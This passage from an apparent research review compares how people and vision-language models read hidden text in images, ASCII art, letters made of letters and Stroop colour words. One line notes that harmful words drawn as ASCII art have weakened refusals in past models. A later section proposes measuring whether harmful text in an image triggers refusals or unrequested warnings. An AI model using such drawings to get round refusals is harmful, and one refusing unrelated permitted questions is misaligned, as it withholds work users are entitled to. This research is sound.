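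A more basic problem with using HC-Bench to compare models with people is that Li and colleagues report no human scores, though they say that people find the hidden content instinctively. Peng and colleagues asked two people to read the 56 hidden words, with squinting allowed, and the two read an average of 35.7% of them. The models did much worse, scoring 2% to 5%, but many of these pictures are hard for people too.

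### Hidden text from a moderation system

The same study by Peng and colleagues, from October 2026, includes a larger test with much stronger human results. They collected 1,076 images, mostly profile photos, from a commercial system that checks uploads for forbidden content. People had hidden web addresses, contact details and slogans in the images, usually in a mixture of Chinese characters and Latin letters.

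Peng and colleagues scored each transcription by its similarity to the correct text. If *d* is the number of single-character edits that separate the two strings and L is the length of the longer one, then

score = 100 × (1 − d / L)

A transcription with errors in half or more of its characters scores 0. Six people averaged 98.6. The models scored as follows on the original images and on two reduced versions:

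| Model | Original | One-eighth scale | 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |

The gap between people and models is real, but the way the images were chosen probably enlarges it. The uploaders wanted people to see the text and software to miss it, and Peng and colleagues chose the images as examples of this. Human transcriptions also served as the correct answers, so any text that people overlooked could not lower the human score.

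GPT-6 Astra replied that it could not read the text or view the image in 561 of the 1,076 cases. Without those replies, its average score would be about 17, close to Gemini's. Claude and Gemini never gave this kind of reply to the original images, but they often reported no text. The ranking of these three models therefore reflects how they respond to unclear images as well as how well they read.

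### Where the reading fails

Peng and colleagues then studied Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model whose activations they could examine. They generated 500 pairs of similar scenes, one with hidden text and one without, and trained linear probes on the output of several layers of the image encoder. They evaluated the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen picture with text than to one without. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, so the encoder's output contains information about whether text is present even when the model reports none.

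Identifying the letters was much harder. Other probes had to detect which of ten Chinese characters or ten Latin letters a picture contained. The best layer gave an AUC of 0.72 for Chinese and 0.61 for Latin, above chance but far too low for reliable reading.

Part of the difficulty is locating the letters. These probes averaged all the patches in the picture, most of which contain no letter. When the researchers averaged only the patches along the letters' strokes, the AUC at one middle layer was 0.77, compared with 0.68 for the same number of patches chosen at random from the area around the text. They needed this control because selecting patches that follow the strokes exactly also reveals the letter's shape. Even the exact selection did not make the letters easy to identify, so location can only be part of the problem.

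The researchers next considered three reasons why shrinking a picture might help. It removes fine texture, reduces the number of visual tokens (the vectors the language model receives from the encoder), and may change the contrast. Raising the contrast alone did not help, as the score went from 26.4 to 25.9. This may explain why Li and colleagues had almost no success when they tried to imitate squinting by adjusting brightness and contrast.

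Removing fine texture clearly helped. Blurring the full-size images raised the score to 39.3 while leaving the typical number of visual tokens at 400. Limiting the input to 64 tokens gave 29.2, and a stronger blur with the same 64 tokens gave 67.0. In the table, the images at both reduced sizes reached the encoder of Qwen3.5-9B as about 64 tokens, but the 40 × 40 version contained less fine detail and scored 30 points higher. The texture that lowers the score is faint, as frequencies above one cycle per 16 pixels make up only about 2% of the energy in the original images.

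The number of tokens may still matter. No amount of blur at full size raised the score above about 41, while blur at 64 tokens reached 67. The model could have done better because it had fewer tokens to search through, but the blur was also stronger, and using fewer tokens removes some detail by itself. Each letter also covers fewer patches in a smaller image, which could make its strokes easier to combine. To separate these explanations, researchers could paste a reduced picture onto a large blank canvas, which would restore the number of tokens while keeping the letters small and the fine texture out.

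The evidence from other hidden-text pictures is mixed. Gao and colleagues also found that shrinking such pictures improved accuracy, but shrinking them and then enlarging them to their original size, which blurs them, reduced it. If blur were all that mattered, both should have helped.

### Teaching a model to read the original image

When Qwen3.5-9B received a small version of the image alongside the original, its score rose from 26.5 to 59.0. The small version adds no information, so the model had failed to use information already in the original. Peng and colleagues then trained the model to work without the small version. A student copy of the model saw only the original image and wrote a transcription. An unchanged teacher copy also received the small version and the correct answer. Training moved the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's.

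The model trained with the new method scored 88.6 on the original images, compared with 72.5 for ordinary training on correct answers. Ordinary training also lowered the model's score on questions about documents from 95.9 to 64.7, while the new method lowered it only to 93.0. For Chinese characters, the AUC of the probes rose from 0.72 to 0.98. But the method is not yet dependable. On another small model, Ministral 3-3B, it scored 12.5, compared with 48.1 for ordinary training.

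One of the researchers' controls complicates the conclusion that the model learned to use coarse visual information. When the teacher received the correct answer but no reduced view, the student scored 41.8. When the teacher received the reduced view of a different picture, the student still scored 78.6, so most of the gain did not depend on seeing the right picture at a smaller size. The matching view added another 10 points, which is better evidence that coarse visual information helped.

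Training the image encoder matters most. Peng and colleagues reached 71.1 by training only the encoder and 29.3 by training only the language part. Gao and colleagues found a larger gap on their own hidden-text pictures, where a Qwen2.5-VL model reached 86.7% accuracy after they trained its encoder and 0% after they trained its language part. They argue that a model cannot recover by reasoning the details that its encoder has discarded. The results support this claim for ordinary prompting and language training, but they also show that existing encoders can learn to keep those details. Gao and colleagues' model did not transfer its new skill to other visual styles. Peng and colleagues' model did better, reading 44.6% of the hidden words in HC-Bench, compared with 1.8% before training and 35.7% for the two people.

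### Whether blur helps people and models for the same reason

Shrinking a picture can help both people and models find hidden content, but models depend on it far more. With Decoy Font, people read the shaded text almost as well at full size as in the small image, while the models' scores rose from 0% at full size to nearly 100% in the small image. Neither people nor models could read the outlined text in the small image, but this isn't evidence of a shared mechanism, because shrinking had removed the outlines.

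The difference may arise because models use a wider range of frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues had 14 people and 76 image networks sort noisy photographs into 16 categories. People used the same one-octave channel that they use for letters. The networks' channels were two to four times as wide, so noise at frequencies that people ignore still disrupted them. If vision-language models have similarly wide channels, sharp outlines or fine texture could interfere with how they read coarse letters without affecting people. This is an extrapolation, because the networks dated from 2023 or earlier and classified objects rather than reading text.

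Researchers could test whether models miss hidden text because their channels are wider than people's. They could hide large letters behind texture from one frequency band at a time, starting close to the letters' own frequencies and moving further away. If wider channels are the cause, the harm to reading should fall off quickly for people as the texture moves out of their channel, but continue over several octaves for models. If it falls off equally quickly for both, wider channels cannot explain the models' failures. Human participants would have to keep a fixed distance and see each picture only briefly, so that they could not make the letters easier to read by squinting or leaning back.

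The 1983 portraits suggest another test, which could show whether models have trouble with grouping as well as interference. Adding fine noise to the portraits while leaving their sharp structure in place made them easier for people to recognise, and researchers could do the same to pictures with hidden letters. If models miss the letters only because high frequencies interfere, the noise should make their transcriptions worse. If their transcriptions improve, models probably also make the human mistake of organising the picture around its sharp edges.

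## Words drawn or laid out with other characters

A large letter can be made of small letters, so that a reader could read either the large letter or the small ones. Psychologists have used such figures since the 1970s to test whether people see a whole before its parts. ASCII art similarly forms larger shapes from keyboard characters, and AI models often read the characters but miss what they form.

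### Large letters made of small ones

Navon (1977), in *Forest Before Trees*, showed people figures such as a large H made of small H's, where the two levels agree, or a large H made of small S's, where they conflict. In two experiments, people responded to a spoken letter name while looking at a figure. The large letter interfered with their responses, but the small ones did not. In another experiment, people identified either the large letter or the small ones. They identified the large letter faster, and conflicting small letters did not slow them down. When they were identifying the small letters, a conflicting large letter did slow them down. Navon concluded that people take in the overall structure of a scene before its details.

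Small letters are also harder to see, so size alone might explain the result. Navon's follow-up, *How many trees does it take to make a forest?*, tested this with patterns that had very few elements. People judged whether two patterns were the same, and the study compared how quickly they noticed differences in the whole and in the parts. Size could explain the advantage of the whole in triangular patterns, but in rectangular patterns the advantage was larger than size could explain and did not depend on the number or spacing of the elements.

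In *Global and Local Visual Processing*, Rezvani, Katanforoush and colleagues (2023) used large circles and squares made of 12 small circles or squares, and varied their size and spacing. The large shapes were 3 to 9 degrees of visual angle across, and the small ones were 7.5%, 12.5% or 17.5% as wide as the whole. Across two experiments with 14 participants each, people averaged 693 milliseconds to judge the large shape and 822 milliseconds to judge the small ones.

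When people compared a figure with a single plain shape, conflict between the large and small shapes reliably slowed only their judgements of the small shapes, much as in 1977. In this task, the large shape had no reliable advantage when the small shapes were at their largest relative to the whole, or when the figure was 7.5 degrees or more across, though with so few participants a small advantage could have gone undetected. When people compared two figures with each other, conflict slowed judgements of both the large and small shapes, and the large shape had an advantage at every size and spacing.

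### Words on more than one line

Posters and shop signs often split a word over several lines, which puts neighbouring letters far apart. Perea, Marcet and colleagues (2022) used this layout in *Reading about a RELO-VUTION* to study the transposed-letter effect in Spanish, always putting the two altered letters on different lines. In English, this would be like comparing RELO- above VUTION, which swaps two letters of *revolution*, with RENO- above CUTION, which replaces them. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for strings on one line and the second is for strings split over lines. Each effect is the difference between swapped-letter and replaced-letter strings.

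| Layout | Response time for real words (ms) | Effect in errors (points) | Effect in response time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines, read downwards | 788, 957 | 26.3, 15.9 | 92, 69 |
| Two lines, read upwards | 800, 1,016 | 13.5, 13.6 | 89, 26 |
| One syllable per line | 802, 1,078 | 22.2, 15.3 | 80, 13 |

People took 170 to 280 milliseconds longer to recognise real words in the new layouts, but they still mistook many strings with swapped letters for the original word. The effect of swapping letters almost disappeared from response times in two of the layouts. Perea and colleagues give more weight to the errors because response times in unfamiliar layouts are long and variable, which makes small differences hard to detect.

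These layouts, like the zigzag layout of *cholocate*, are a problem for the overlap model. The researchers extended the model to two dimensions and calculated how well each string matched its word on a scale from 0 to 1. For *literatura*, strings with swapped letters scored 0.056 higher than strings with replaced letters when written on one line, but only 0.007 higher when split across two. The model thus predicted almost no effect across lines, but for words split at the same point, the effect in people's errors fell only from 24 to 15 points. Perea and colleagues suggest that readers may copy the letters into short-term memory and lose track of their order there. Open bigrams could also explain the result if readers form the same letter pairs whatever the layout.

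The effect also stays strong in words written vertically, with one letter below another, according to earlier experiments that Perea and colleagues cite. It shrank in a 2009 experiment that arranged the letters of English words in syllable blocks, as Korean writing does. People accepted 14.9% of strings such as *widsom* as words in this layout, compared with 41.2% in ordinary print. But they took almost 1,700 milliseconds to respond, compared with less than 700 for ordinary print, and extra time is known to reduce such errors.

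### How a drawing becomes a line of tokens

When a word runs over two lines, its characters still spell the word if a reader takes them in order. This is not true of ASCII art. Here is the word HI, with dots in place of blank spaces:

```
#..#.###
#..#..#.
####..#.
#..#..#.
#..#.###
```

A language model that receives this as typed text gets a single sequence, in which ⏎ stands for the line-break character:

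`#..#.###⏎#..#..#.⏎####..#.⏎#..#..#.⏎#..#.###`

If a drawing is *w* characters wide, the character in row *r* and column *c* has this position in the sequence:

position = (r − 1)(w + 1) + c

The five characters in the left stroke of the H are therefore at positions 1, 10, 19, 28 and 37. In a drawing 80 characters wide, a character and the one directly below it are 81 places apart.

The tokenizer then groups characters without regard to columns. It may turn the four # signs in the third row into one token but keep the # at the start of the first row separate. *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) points out that parts of the same vertical line can become different tokens because they have different neighbours. *Whiteboard-of-Thought* (Menon, Zemel and Vondrick, 2024) compares the result to hearing ASCII art read aloud.

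Models can still recover some spatial information from typed text, since attention can link tokens that are far apart. In *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models grids of up to eight labelled objects and asked where one object was relative to another. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 90.1% of questions correctly from the grid and 85.8% from a description in sentences. When it had to draw the grid from a description, it placed only 53.6% of the relations correctly. Such grids are easier to read than ASCII art because each object has a written label, whereas a drawn H has to be recognised from the arrangement of other characters.

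### Recognising drawings of objects

*ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test of ASCII art, and a September 2025 revision extended it to newer models. It contains 3,526 drawings by human artists, covering 359 concepts. For each drawing, a model chooses among four answers from the same group, so the wrong answers for a dog are other animals. Three people answered 100 questions each and averaged 98.3%. Annotators had already removed drawings they found ambiguous or unrecognisable, so people would probably do less well on ASCII art in general.

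The models received each drawing as typed text, as an image, or as both. These are some of their scores, in percent, where guessing would give 25:

| Model | Text | Image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7 | 83.1 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | 82.6 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.5 | 60.7 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31.3 | 40.4 | 36.7 |
| CogVLM2 (open) | 24.7 | 67.8 | 66.7 |
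| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 25.1 | 34.8 | 37.0 |

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored highest with both text and images. With text, the best open model, DeepSeek-V3, scored only 35.9%. CogVLM2 did no better than chance with text but came fourth with images, so a model's score in one format is a poor predictor of its score in the other.

Models did better on small drawings when the input was text, and on larger drawings when it was an image. A few consecutive characters in a small drawing can be enough to suggest a dog's face, while larger drawings look more like ordinary pictures. The worse results on larger text drawings are what we would expect if models recognise short runs of characters but have trouble connecting rows.

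Training the text model Qwen3-8B to choose the right answers did not improve its score of 28.3%. Training it on GPT-5's explanations, which describe the parts of each drawing, raised the score to 35.7%. Jia and colleagues think that the model learned to combine memorised fragments, but that tokenization still prevented it from seeing the whole drawing.

A model sometimes succeeded on different drawings when given text than when given images, so a model that combined the two well should have scored higher with both. Jia and colleagues report that adding text to the image always lowered performance, by up to 12.2 points, but in their full results five open models gained between 0.2 and 2.7 points. None of the leading models improved.

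*ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with 5,135 drawings in 752 classes. GPT-5-mini scored 62.0% when given the drawings as text, 84.1% as images and 73.8% as both. But GPT-4o scored 80.3% with text, almost twice its score on ASCIIEval. ASCIIBench's wrong answers may have been easier to rule out, or some of its drawings may have contained helpful words, which ASCIIEval had removed.

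Luo and colleagues also displayed the drawings in a font whose characters have different widths, which disturbs the vertical alignment. GPT-5 still recognised 71% of them from images. The researchers take this as evidence that models rely on the characters more than on their arrangement. But they give no score for GPT-5 with the normal font, so it is unclear how much accuracy the model lost.

### Reading the characters or seeing the shape

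In ASCIIEval, some newer open models did worse than older ones when given images. Qwen-VL scored 52.3%, while its successor Qwen2.5-VL scored 34.8%. Open models that did well on two tests of reading text in images tended to do worse on ASCIIEval. Jia and colleagues conclude that developers have trained these models so heavily to read small characters that the models have become worse at seeing the shapes the characters form.

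Qwen2.5-VL's score rose as the researchers lowered the maximum image resolution in four steps, reaching 38.8%, 40.6%, 47.7% and then 52.3%, matching the older model. At low resolution, neighbouring characters merge into continuous strokes, so the model can no longer read them individually, but the outline of the drawing remains. Removing fine detail from pictures with hidden letters has a similar benefit.

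This experiment is better evidence of competition between the two levels than the correlation, because it changes only the image, while the correlation compares models that differ in many ways besides their skill at reading text. The difference between the two Qwen models may come partly from the resolution at which they normally process images.

The trade-off can also change with training. Much as with hidden text, training on about 11,800 other drawings raised Qwen2.5-VL's score to 75.5% when the researchers adjusted only its image encoder, compared with 36.0% when they adjusted only its language part. They report that this did not damage the model's core abilities.

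### Recognising drawn words

ASCIIEval and ASCIIBench both test pictures of objects, and ASCIIEval deliberately excludes words. Reading a drawn word is a different task because a reader has to identify most of the letters to know the word, whereas a pair of ears may be enough to pick a cat from four choices.

Menon and colleagues tested GPT-4o on words drawn with other characters, taken from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The model read 24.8% of the words correctly when given them as typed text and 22.0% when given them as images. Its wrong answers to the images included "hello world" and "Google", perhaps because this kind of lettering is common in computing.

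The typed words came in five styles of lettering, and GPT-4o read words correctly in only two of them. One style adds a few characters to the word's ordinary letters, and GPT-4o read all of these words. The other builds each large letter from small copies of itself, like Navon's figures with matching levels, and GPT-4o read half of these. In both styles, a model can find the word's letters without seeing any large shape, but the other three styles require it to see the shapes.

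The model's overall accuracy rose sharply, to 66.4%, when Menon and colleagues had it write a program to turn the typed characters into a picture of its own design and then read that picture. It scored 92.1% in a three-dimensional style but only 11.8% in a dot-matrix style. It could evidently recognise many of the letters once they were drawn more clearly.

Newer models also failed a harder test in April 2026. Chong drew 500 random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits in more than 50 styles. When given the drawings as text, none of the six models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, transcribed any string exactly. When given them as images, Gemini 3 Flash got 0.16% right and the others got none.

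Exact scores make the models look worse at reading individual characters than they are. Gemini 3 Flash's transcriptions were on average 39% similar to the correct strings when it was given text and 55% similar when it was given images. A reader who identified each character correctly 55% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 11 characters right about once in 700 tries (0.55¹¹). Because the strings are random, people and models also can't use their knowledge of words to help read them. Chong assumed that people would find the strings easy to read but did not test this, so the size of the gap between people and models is unknown.

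Harmful words drawn with other characters have weakened refusals in past models, as both Menon and colleagues and Jia and colleagues note.

### Whether models reverse Navon's effect

People usually identify a large letter faster than the small ones that form it, but models often seem to detect only the small ones. In the closest test of this contrast, *Text Speaks Louder than Vision*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2025) drew 100 words with negative meanings out of various small characters and asked five models whether each image's tone was positive, neutral or negative. None of the small characters had a negative meaning, so a negative answer suggested that the model had detected the large word.

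GPT-4o gave this answer for every word made of solid blocks or simple symbols. Its score fell to 60% with digits, 4% with letters and 0% with small positive words. Wang and colleagues conclude that models prioritize text over visual shape, and do so more as the text becomes more meaningful. Hua and West (2026), in *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art*, found broadly the same pattern in eight newer models. These models also tended to notice the large word less often at higher resolution.

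Meaning cannot be the whole explanation, though. The other four models in the 2025 test, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, recognised between 30% and 84% of the words made of blocks but none of those made of simple symbols, which have no more meaning than blocks do. Gaps between the symbols may have broken up the large letters. Smiling emojis are clearly positive, yet models noticed between 23% and 92% of the words made of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that models treat emojis as parts of a picture rather than as text.

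The spacing results partly resemble those for people. GPT-4o generally recognised words made of simple symbols better when the symbols were small and close together. In one of Rezvani and colleagues' tasks, the large shape likewise had a reliable advantage only when the small shapes were not too large relative to the whole.

Navon told people which level to identify and measured interference from the other level, whereas Wang and colleagues asked about the tone of the whole image, so a model could have seen a large negative word and still given more weight to dozens of small positive ones. When they showed GPT-4o the plain word beside the drawing and asked how similar the two looked, it recognised 55% of the words made of letters, up from 4%. Its score for words made of lines of poetry stayed at 0%. Some of the failures with letters therefore depended on what the model was asked to look for.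 The researchers did not test people on the same images.

A matched experiment would give people and models the same single letters. The 3,250 images in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) are a good starting point. They combine each large letter with each different small letter at five positions (26 × 25 × 5). Researchers would need to add figures whose large and small letters match. They would also need to check that the large and small letters are equally legible on their own, for example by making the large letters out of dots and arranging the small letters in a plain rectangle.

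People and models would then identify the large letter in one set of trials and the small letters in another. With displays brief enough for people to make mistakes, researchers could use the same measure for both:

interference = accuracy when the levels agree − accuracy when they conflict

If models reverse Navon's effect, small letters should interfere with reading the large letter more than the large letter interferes with reading the small ones. People should show the opposite pattern. Tests should also vary the letters' sizes and spacing, because small letters that fit inside one image patch may affect a model differently from letters that spread over several. If conflicting small letters do not lower a model's accuracy when the prompt specifies which level to read, its apparent preference for them comes from how it interprets questions that don't specify a level, not from an inability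 to see the large letter.

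## Reading a word when asked to ignore it

A word can compete with the colour of its ink, much as the large and small letters in Navon's figures compete with each other. When the word RED is printed in blue, people take longer to name the ink colour than they take to name the colour of a blue square. This delay is called the Stroop effect. Vision-language models often name the wrong colour for such words, whereas people are just slower to answer. This matters for refusal because a picture can contain harmful words unrelated to the user's question.

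### The original experiments

In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) asked 100 students to name the colours of 100 squares and the ink colours of 100 colour words, none of which was printed in the colour it named. The squares took an average of 63.3 seconds and the words 110.3, an increase of 74%. The students had to correct their mistakes, and fewer than 1% of their answers stayed wrong. When another 70 students read the words aloud instead, conflicting ink slowed them by only 2.3 seconds per 100 words, which could be due to chance. In *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect*, MacLeod (1991) repeated both experiments with very similar results.

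The effect develops as children learn to read. According to MacLeod's review, it is very small in first grade, largest in second and third grade, and then declines until about age 60. In one study he cites, poor readers named colours faster than they read words, and the colours interfered with their reading of the words. *The temporal dynamics of the Stroop effect* (2023) adds that the effect follows an uneven course in schoolchildren, but shows a steady trend once researchers take reading level into account.

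Reading speed does not seem to fully explain why words interfere with naming colours. If words interfered only because people read them faster than they name colours, showing the colour well before the word should make the colour interfere with reading. MacLeod describes an experiment in which a head start of up to 400 milliseconds had no such effect. Practice also matters. In another experiment, people learned to call four unfamiliar shapes by colour names. At first, ink colours interfered with naming the shapes. After long practice, the shape names interfered with naming the ink instead, although people never became faster at naming shapes than colours.

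### What "automatic" means

Psychologists often cite the Stroop effect as proof that reading is automatic. "Automatic" can mean that skilled readers begin to read a word without intending to, or that they process it the same way whatever their task. Elchlepp, Monsell and Lavric (2021), in *How Task Set and Task Switching Modulate Perceptual Processes*, accept the first claim but reject the second. In one of their experiments, people saw strings of red and blue letters. Sometimes they judged the string as a word, for example by deciding whether it was a real one, and sometimes they judged whether its colours formed a symmetrical pattern. Brain signals that distinguish words from nonwords appeared in both tasks, but they were much weaker and later when people judged the colours.

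Narrowing people's attention may stop them from taking in a word's meaning at all. In Labuschagne and Besner's *Automaticity revisited* (2015), 40 students named the ink colour of words that suggest a different colour, such as *sky*, and of neutral words, such as *keg*. When every letter had the same colour and lines marked all of them, students took 22 milliseconds longer on the colour-related words than on the neutral ones. When they had to name the colour of one marked letter that differed from the rest, the difference was 1 millisecond. Symbols between the letters helped keep their attention on that letter.

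The psychologists Maria Augustinova and Ludovic Ferrand argue instead that colouring a single letter reduces competition between possible answers but leaves the processing of meaning intact. In their experiment, which had no gaps between letters, words such as *sky* still slowed people down. But *sky* was not a possible answer in Labuschagne and Besner's experiment, so competition between answers does not easily explain why its effect disappeared there. The difference in letter spacing may explain the conflicting results.

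### Colour words in CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images and their captions. It turns an image and several possible captions into vectors and chooses the caption whose vector is most similar to the image's. OpenAI researchers soon found that CLIP labelled an apple as an iPod when someone stuck a note reading "iPod" on it.

Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, tested this tendency with 100 images. They printed each of ten colour words in each of ten colours, so word and ink matched in 10 images and conflicted in 90. CLIP chose among ten captions of the form "The text is written in red color". It was right for all the matching images but only 18 of the 90 conflicting ones, where guessing would get about 9 right. SigLIP-2, a similar model from Google, got 5 of the conflicting images right.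 Both models identified the written word almost every time.

Making the word less legible weakened its influence on CLIP. CLIP's choice matched the word in 88% of conflicting images at high contrast, 68% at low contrast and none when the letters blended into the background. Its choice matched the word in 87 of the 90 images at the smallest letter size and in 67 at the largest, where the word ran over the edge of the image. Light, normal and bold letters gave nearly identical results. SigLIP-2's preference for the word hardly changed with letter size or weight.

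CLIP's errors also depended on the available answers. With made-up words such as GRIV, it chose the ink colour 78% of the time. But when the researchers used the made-up word *zarp* and added "zarp" to the list of colours, CLIP chose "zarp" for every image. Evidently it picks the caption containing the string in the picture, even if the string is meaningless.

Words also interfere more when they are possible answers. MacLeod cites two studies in which a colour word interfered about twice as much when it named another ink colour in the experiment. Other words slow people down too. *The Stroop Effect Occurs at Multiple Points Along a Cascade of Control* (2019) notes that even pseudowords delay colour naming more than strings of consonants or rows of Xs do.

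The written word does not always determine which caption CLIP matches to a picture. Teker and colleagues also generated ten pictures that were more realistic, such as a green stop sign, and compared how well a caption about the word and a caption about the colour matched each one. The word caption matched better for five pictures and the colour caption for the other five. For example, the word caption was the better match for a green DO NOT ENTER sign, but the colour caption was the better match for a red, crossed-out wifi symbol labelled CONNECTED.

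### An ambiguous question

Teker and colleagues also tested six small, open models that write their own answers. They asked, "What color is the word in this image?" For the word BLUE in red ink, this could mean the colour of the letters or the colour the word names. They made the question ambiguous on purpose but counted only the ink colour as correct.

On the conflicting images, Kosmos-2 never reported the ink colour, InstructBLIP reported it 29% of the time, and LLaVA 54%. BLIP-2 named both colours in 31% of its answers. These figures show which colour a model tends to report, but not whether the word interfered with its answer. A model that says "blue" when the word "blue" is printed in red may have seen the ink clearly but taken the question to be about the word.

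Teker and colleagues say the wording mirrors an ambiguity that people face in the Stroop task. But Stroop told his students to name the colours and ignore the words. They understood the task and did it correctly, so the extra 47 seconds do measure interference.

Clearer questions to Qwen2-VL-7B, a model Alibaba released in 2024, provide better evidence. When Teker and colleagues asked for "the ink color of the text", the model answered correctly for 60% of the conflicting images. When they also told it to ignore the written word, its accuracy fell to 31%. Across a larger set of wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97% and was highest when the question asked for "the color of the letters in this picture".

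Ambiguity cannot explain all of the model's errors, because it gave many wrong answers even when the question was clearly about ink. The 97% also shows that it can usually see the colour. However, the model scored 37% when asked for "the ink color of the letters", one of the worst results, and competition from the word alone does not easily explain why "ink" would make such a difference. A proper measure of interference would keep one clear question and compare conflicting words with neutral words in the same colours.

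### Why the word has more influence

To find out why CLIP favours words over colours, Teker and colleagues compared its vectors for plain patches of colour, grey words and coloured words. Adding words to the colours changed the distances between the vectors more than adding colours to the words did, so the researchers concluded that CLIP represents words more strongly than colours. But a plain patch fills the whole image, whereas a coloured word leaves most of it white, so the two images differ in much more than the presence of a word.

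Their second test changed CLIP's vectors directly. They calculated average vectors μ for each word and each ink colour, using only the dimensions that stayed stable across images. They then edited an image's vector E to replace, say, red with blue:

E′ = E − μ(red) + μ(blue)

An edit succeeded if the new vector was more similar to the caption for blue than to the caption for red. Edits to the word always succeeded, but edits to the ink succeeded only 37% of the time. The ink vectors were about half as long as the word vectors and all pointed in similar directions, so replacing one colour with another changed little. The researchers acknowledge that their method may miss colour information spread over many dimensions.

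These results describe CLIP's final vectors and may not apply to models that use CLIP as their image encoder. LLaVA contains a larger version of CLIP, yet it was the only one of the six models to report the ink color more often than the word when asked the ambiguous question.

### A question inside the picture

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What Color Is the Text?*, tested whether a written word influences a model's answer more when the question is part of the same image. Each picture shows a colour name in ink of a different colour. The researchers either typed the question "What color is the text?" as a normal prompt or printed it in black inside the picture and told the model to answer it. They used 59 colours and tested 16 models, including several released in 2025. The table shows how often, in percent, some of these models answered with the written colour name. In the "similar"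 pairs, the named colour is close to the ink colour.

| Model | Similar, typed question | Similar, question in image | Different, typed question | Different, question in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 47.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 2.0 | 51.0 | 0.0 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B (open) | 10.0 | 78.5 | 5.5 | 45.0 |
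| Qianfan-VL-8B (open) | 11.0 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 80.5 |

Putting the question in the image made every model more likely to answer with the word. For the leading models, though, this happened mostly when the ink colour was similar to the colour the word named. A model that sees the word CHERRY in a slightly different red might reasonably call the ink "cherry", so some of these answers may be approximate colour names.

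The models rarely gave the exact colour, averaging 6.3% correct, because the list includes names such as *puce* and *gamboge* and "blue" counts as wrong for *denim*. When Zhao and colleagues grouped the colours into 11 basic families and kept only pairs from different families, the models were right 38.4% of the time and gave the colour the word named 21.6% of the time. In cases where a model had named the ink correctly when the question was typed, it switched to the written word 51.9% of the time when the question was in the image. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 35.4% to 66.8%, but these switches show that not all the errors come from an inability to name the colours.

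Another possible explanation is the layout, because a picture that contains "What color is the text?" followed by the word RED looks like a question with its answer. Zhao and colleagues argue that the models must have understood the question because they did better when it was typed, but in that version the question was not in the picture, so RED did not look like its answer. Covering a quarter of the letters with blocks reduced Qianfan-VL-8B's word answers on similar pairs from 83.5% to 13.5%. This shows that legibility matters, but a partly covered word also looks less like an answer.

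With an explicit warning about the conflict between word and colour, Qwen3-VL-8B answered with the word on 4% of the different pairs, down from 44.5% without it. The model's accuracy in naming the exact colour rose only from 0.5% to 3%.

### Reading a word without acting on it

A model may read a word that its task does not require, but the word need not influence every later decision. Elchlepp and colleagues showed this in people, whose brains distinguished words from nonwords while they answered a question about colour patterns. A model that names the ink colour correctly may likewise have read the word. We cannot tell from its answer alone, but a linear probe could test whether its activations contain the word's identity.

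Legible harmful text in an image should therefore affect whether a model refuses, even when the user's question is not about the text. The effect may be smaller than in the colour tests, because harmful text is not a possible answer to a question about, say, furniture. However, refusal is a possible response to any request. In a related effect, people take longer to name the ink colour of words such as *war* and *cancer* than of *clock* or *windy*, but this delay does not show that they judge the words to be dangerous.

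To test the prediction, researchers could ask how many chairs are in a picture that also contains a line of text. The text would be either harmful or neutral, with the same length, font and position, and either legible or too blurred for the model to transcribe. If H and N are the rates of refusal with harmful and neutral text, then

effect of reading = (H − N, legible) − (H − N, blurred)

The same calculation works for the rate of wrong answers or unrequested warnings. Xie and Alanwar (2026) found in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that six vision-language models generally gave more weight to more reliable cues when image and text conflicted. The effect should therefore also grow as the text becomes easier to read.

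The prediction would be false if, in a large test, harmful text that the model could transcribe correctly on request did not change its responses. If a probe could still distinguish harmful from neutral text using the model's activations, the model would have encoded the difference without it affecting the responses. If neutral text changed the responses just as much, the cause would be distraction rather than harmful meaning. The question must also have only one reasonable interpretation, so "What does this picture show?" would not work, because a good answer might mention the text.

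## The same text as tokens and as pixels

Many models answer a question less accurately when it appears as a picture of clear black print than when it is typed. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, argue that this modality gap arises mainly because models reason less about pictured questions, and only partly because they misread them. Their evidence is strong for one model on arithmetic and weaker elsewhere.

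### Reading and reasoning in separate passes

Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. Five sets cover general knowledge (MMLU), school science, graduate-level science, school arithmetic and programming, and the researchers turned these questions into plain images. The other two sets ask about documents, for which they used pages of research papers and screenshots of Wikipedia. They presented the questions in five ways:

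- **Typed:** the model receives everything as text.
- **Image only:** one image contains both the question and the instructions.
- **Image with typed instructions:** only the question is in the image.
- **One pass:** the model transcribes the image and solves the problem in the same reply.
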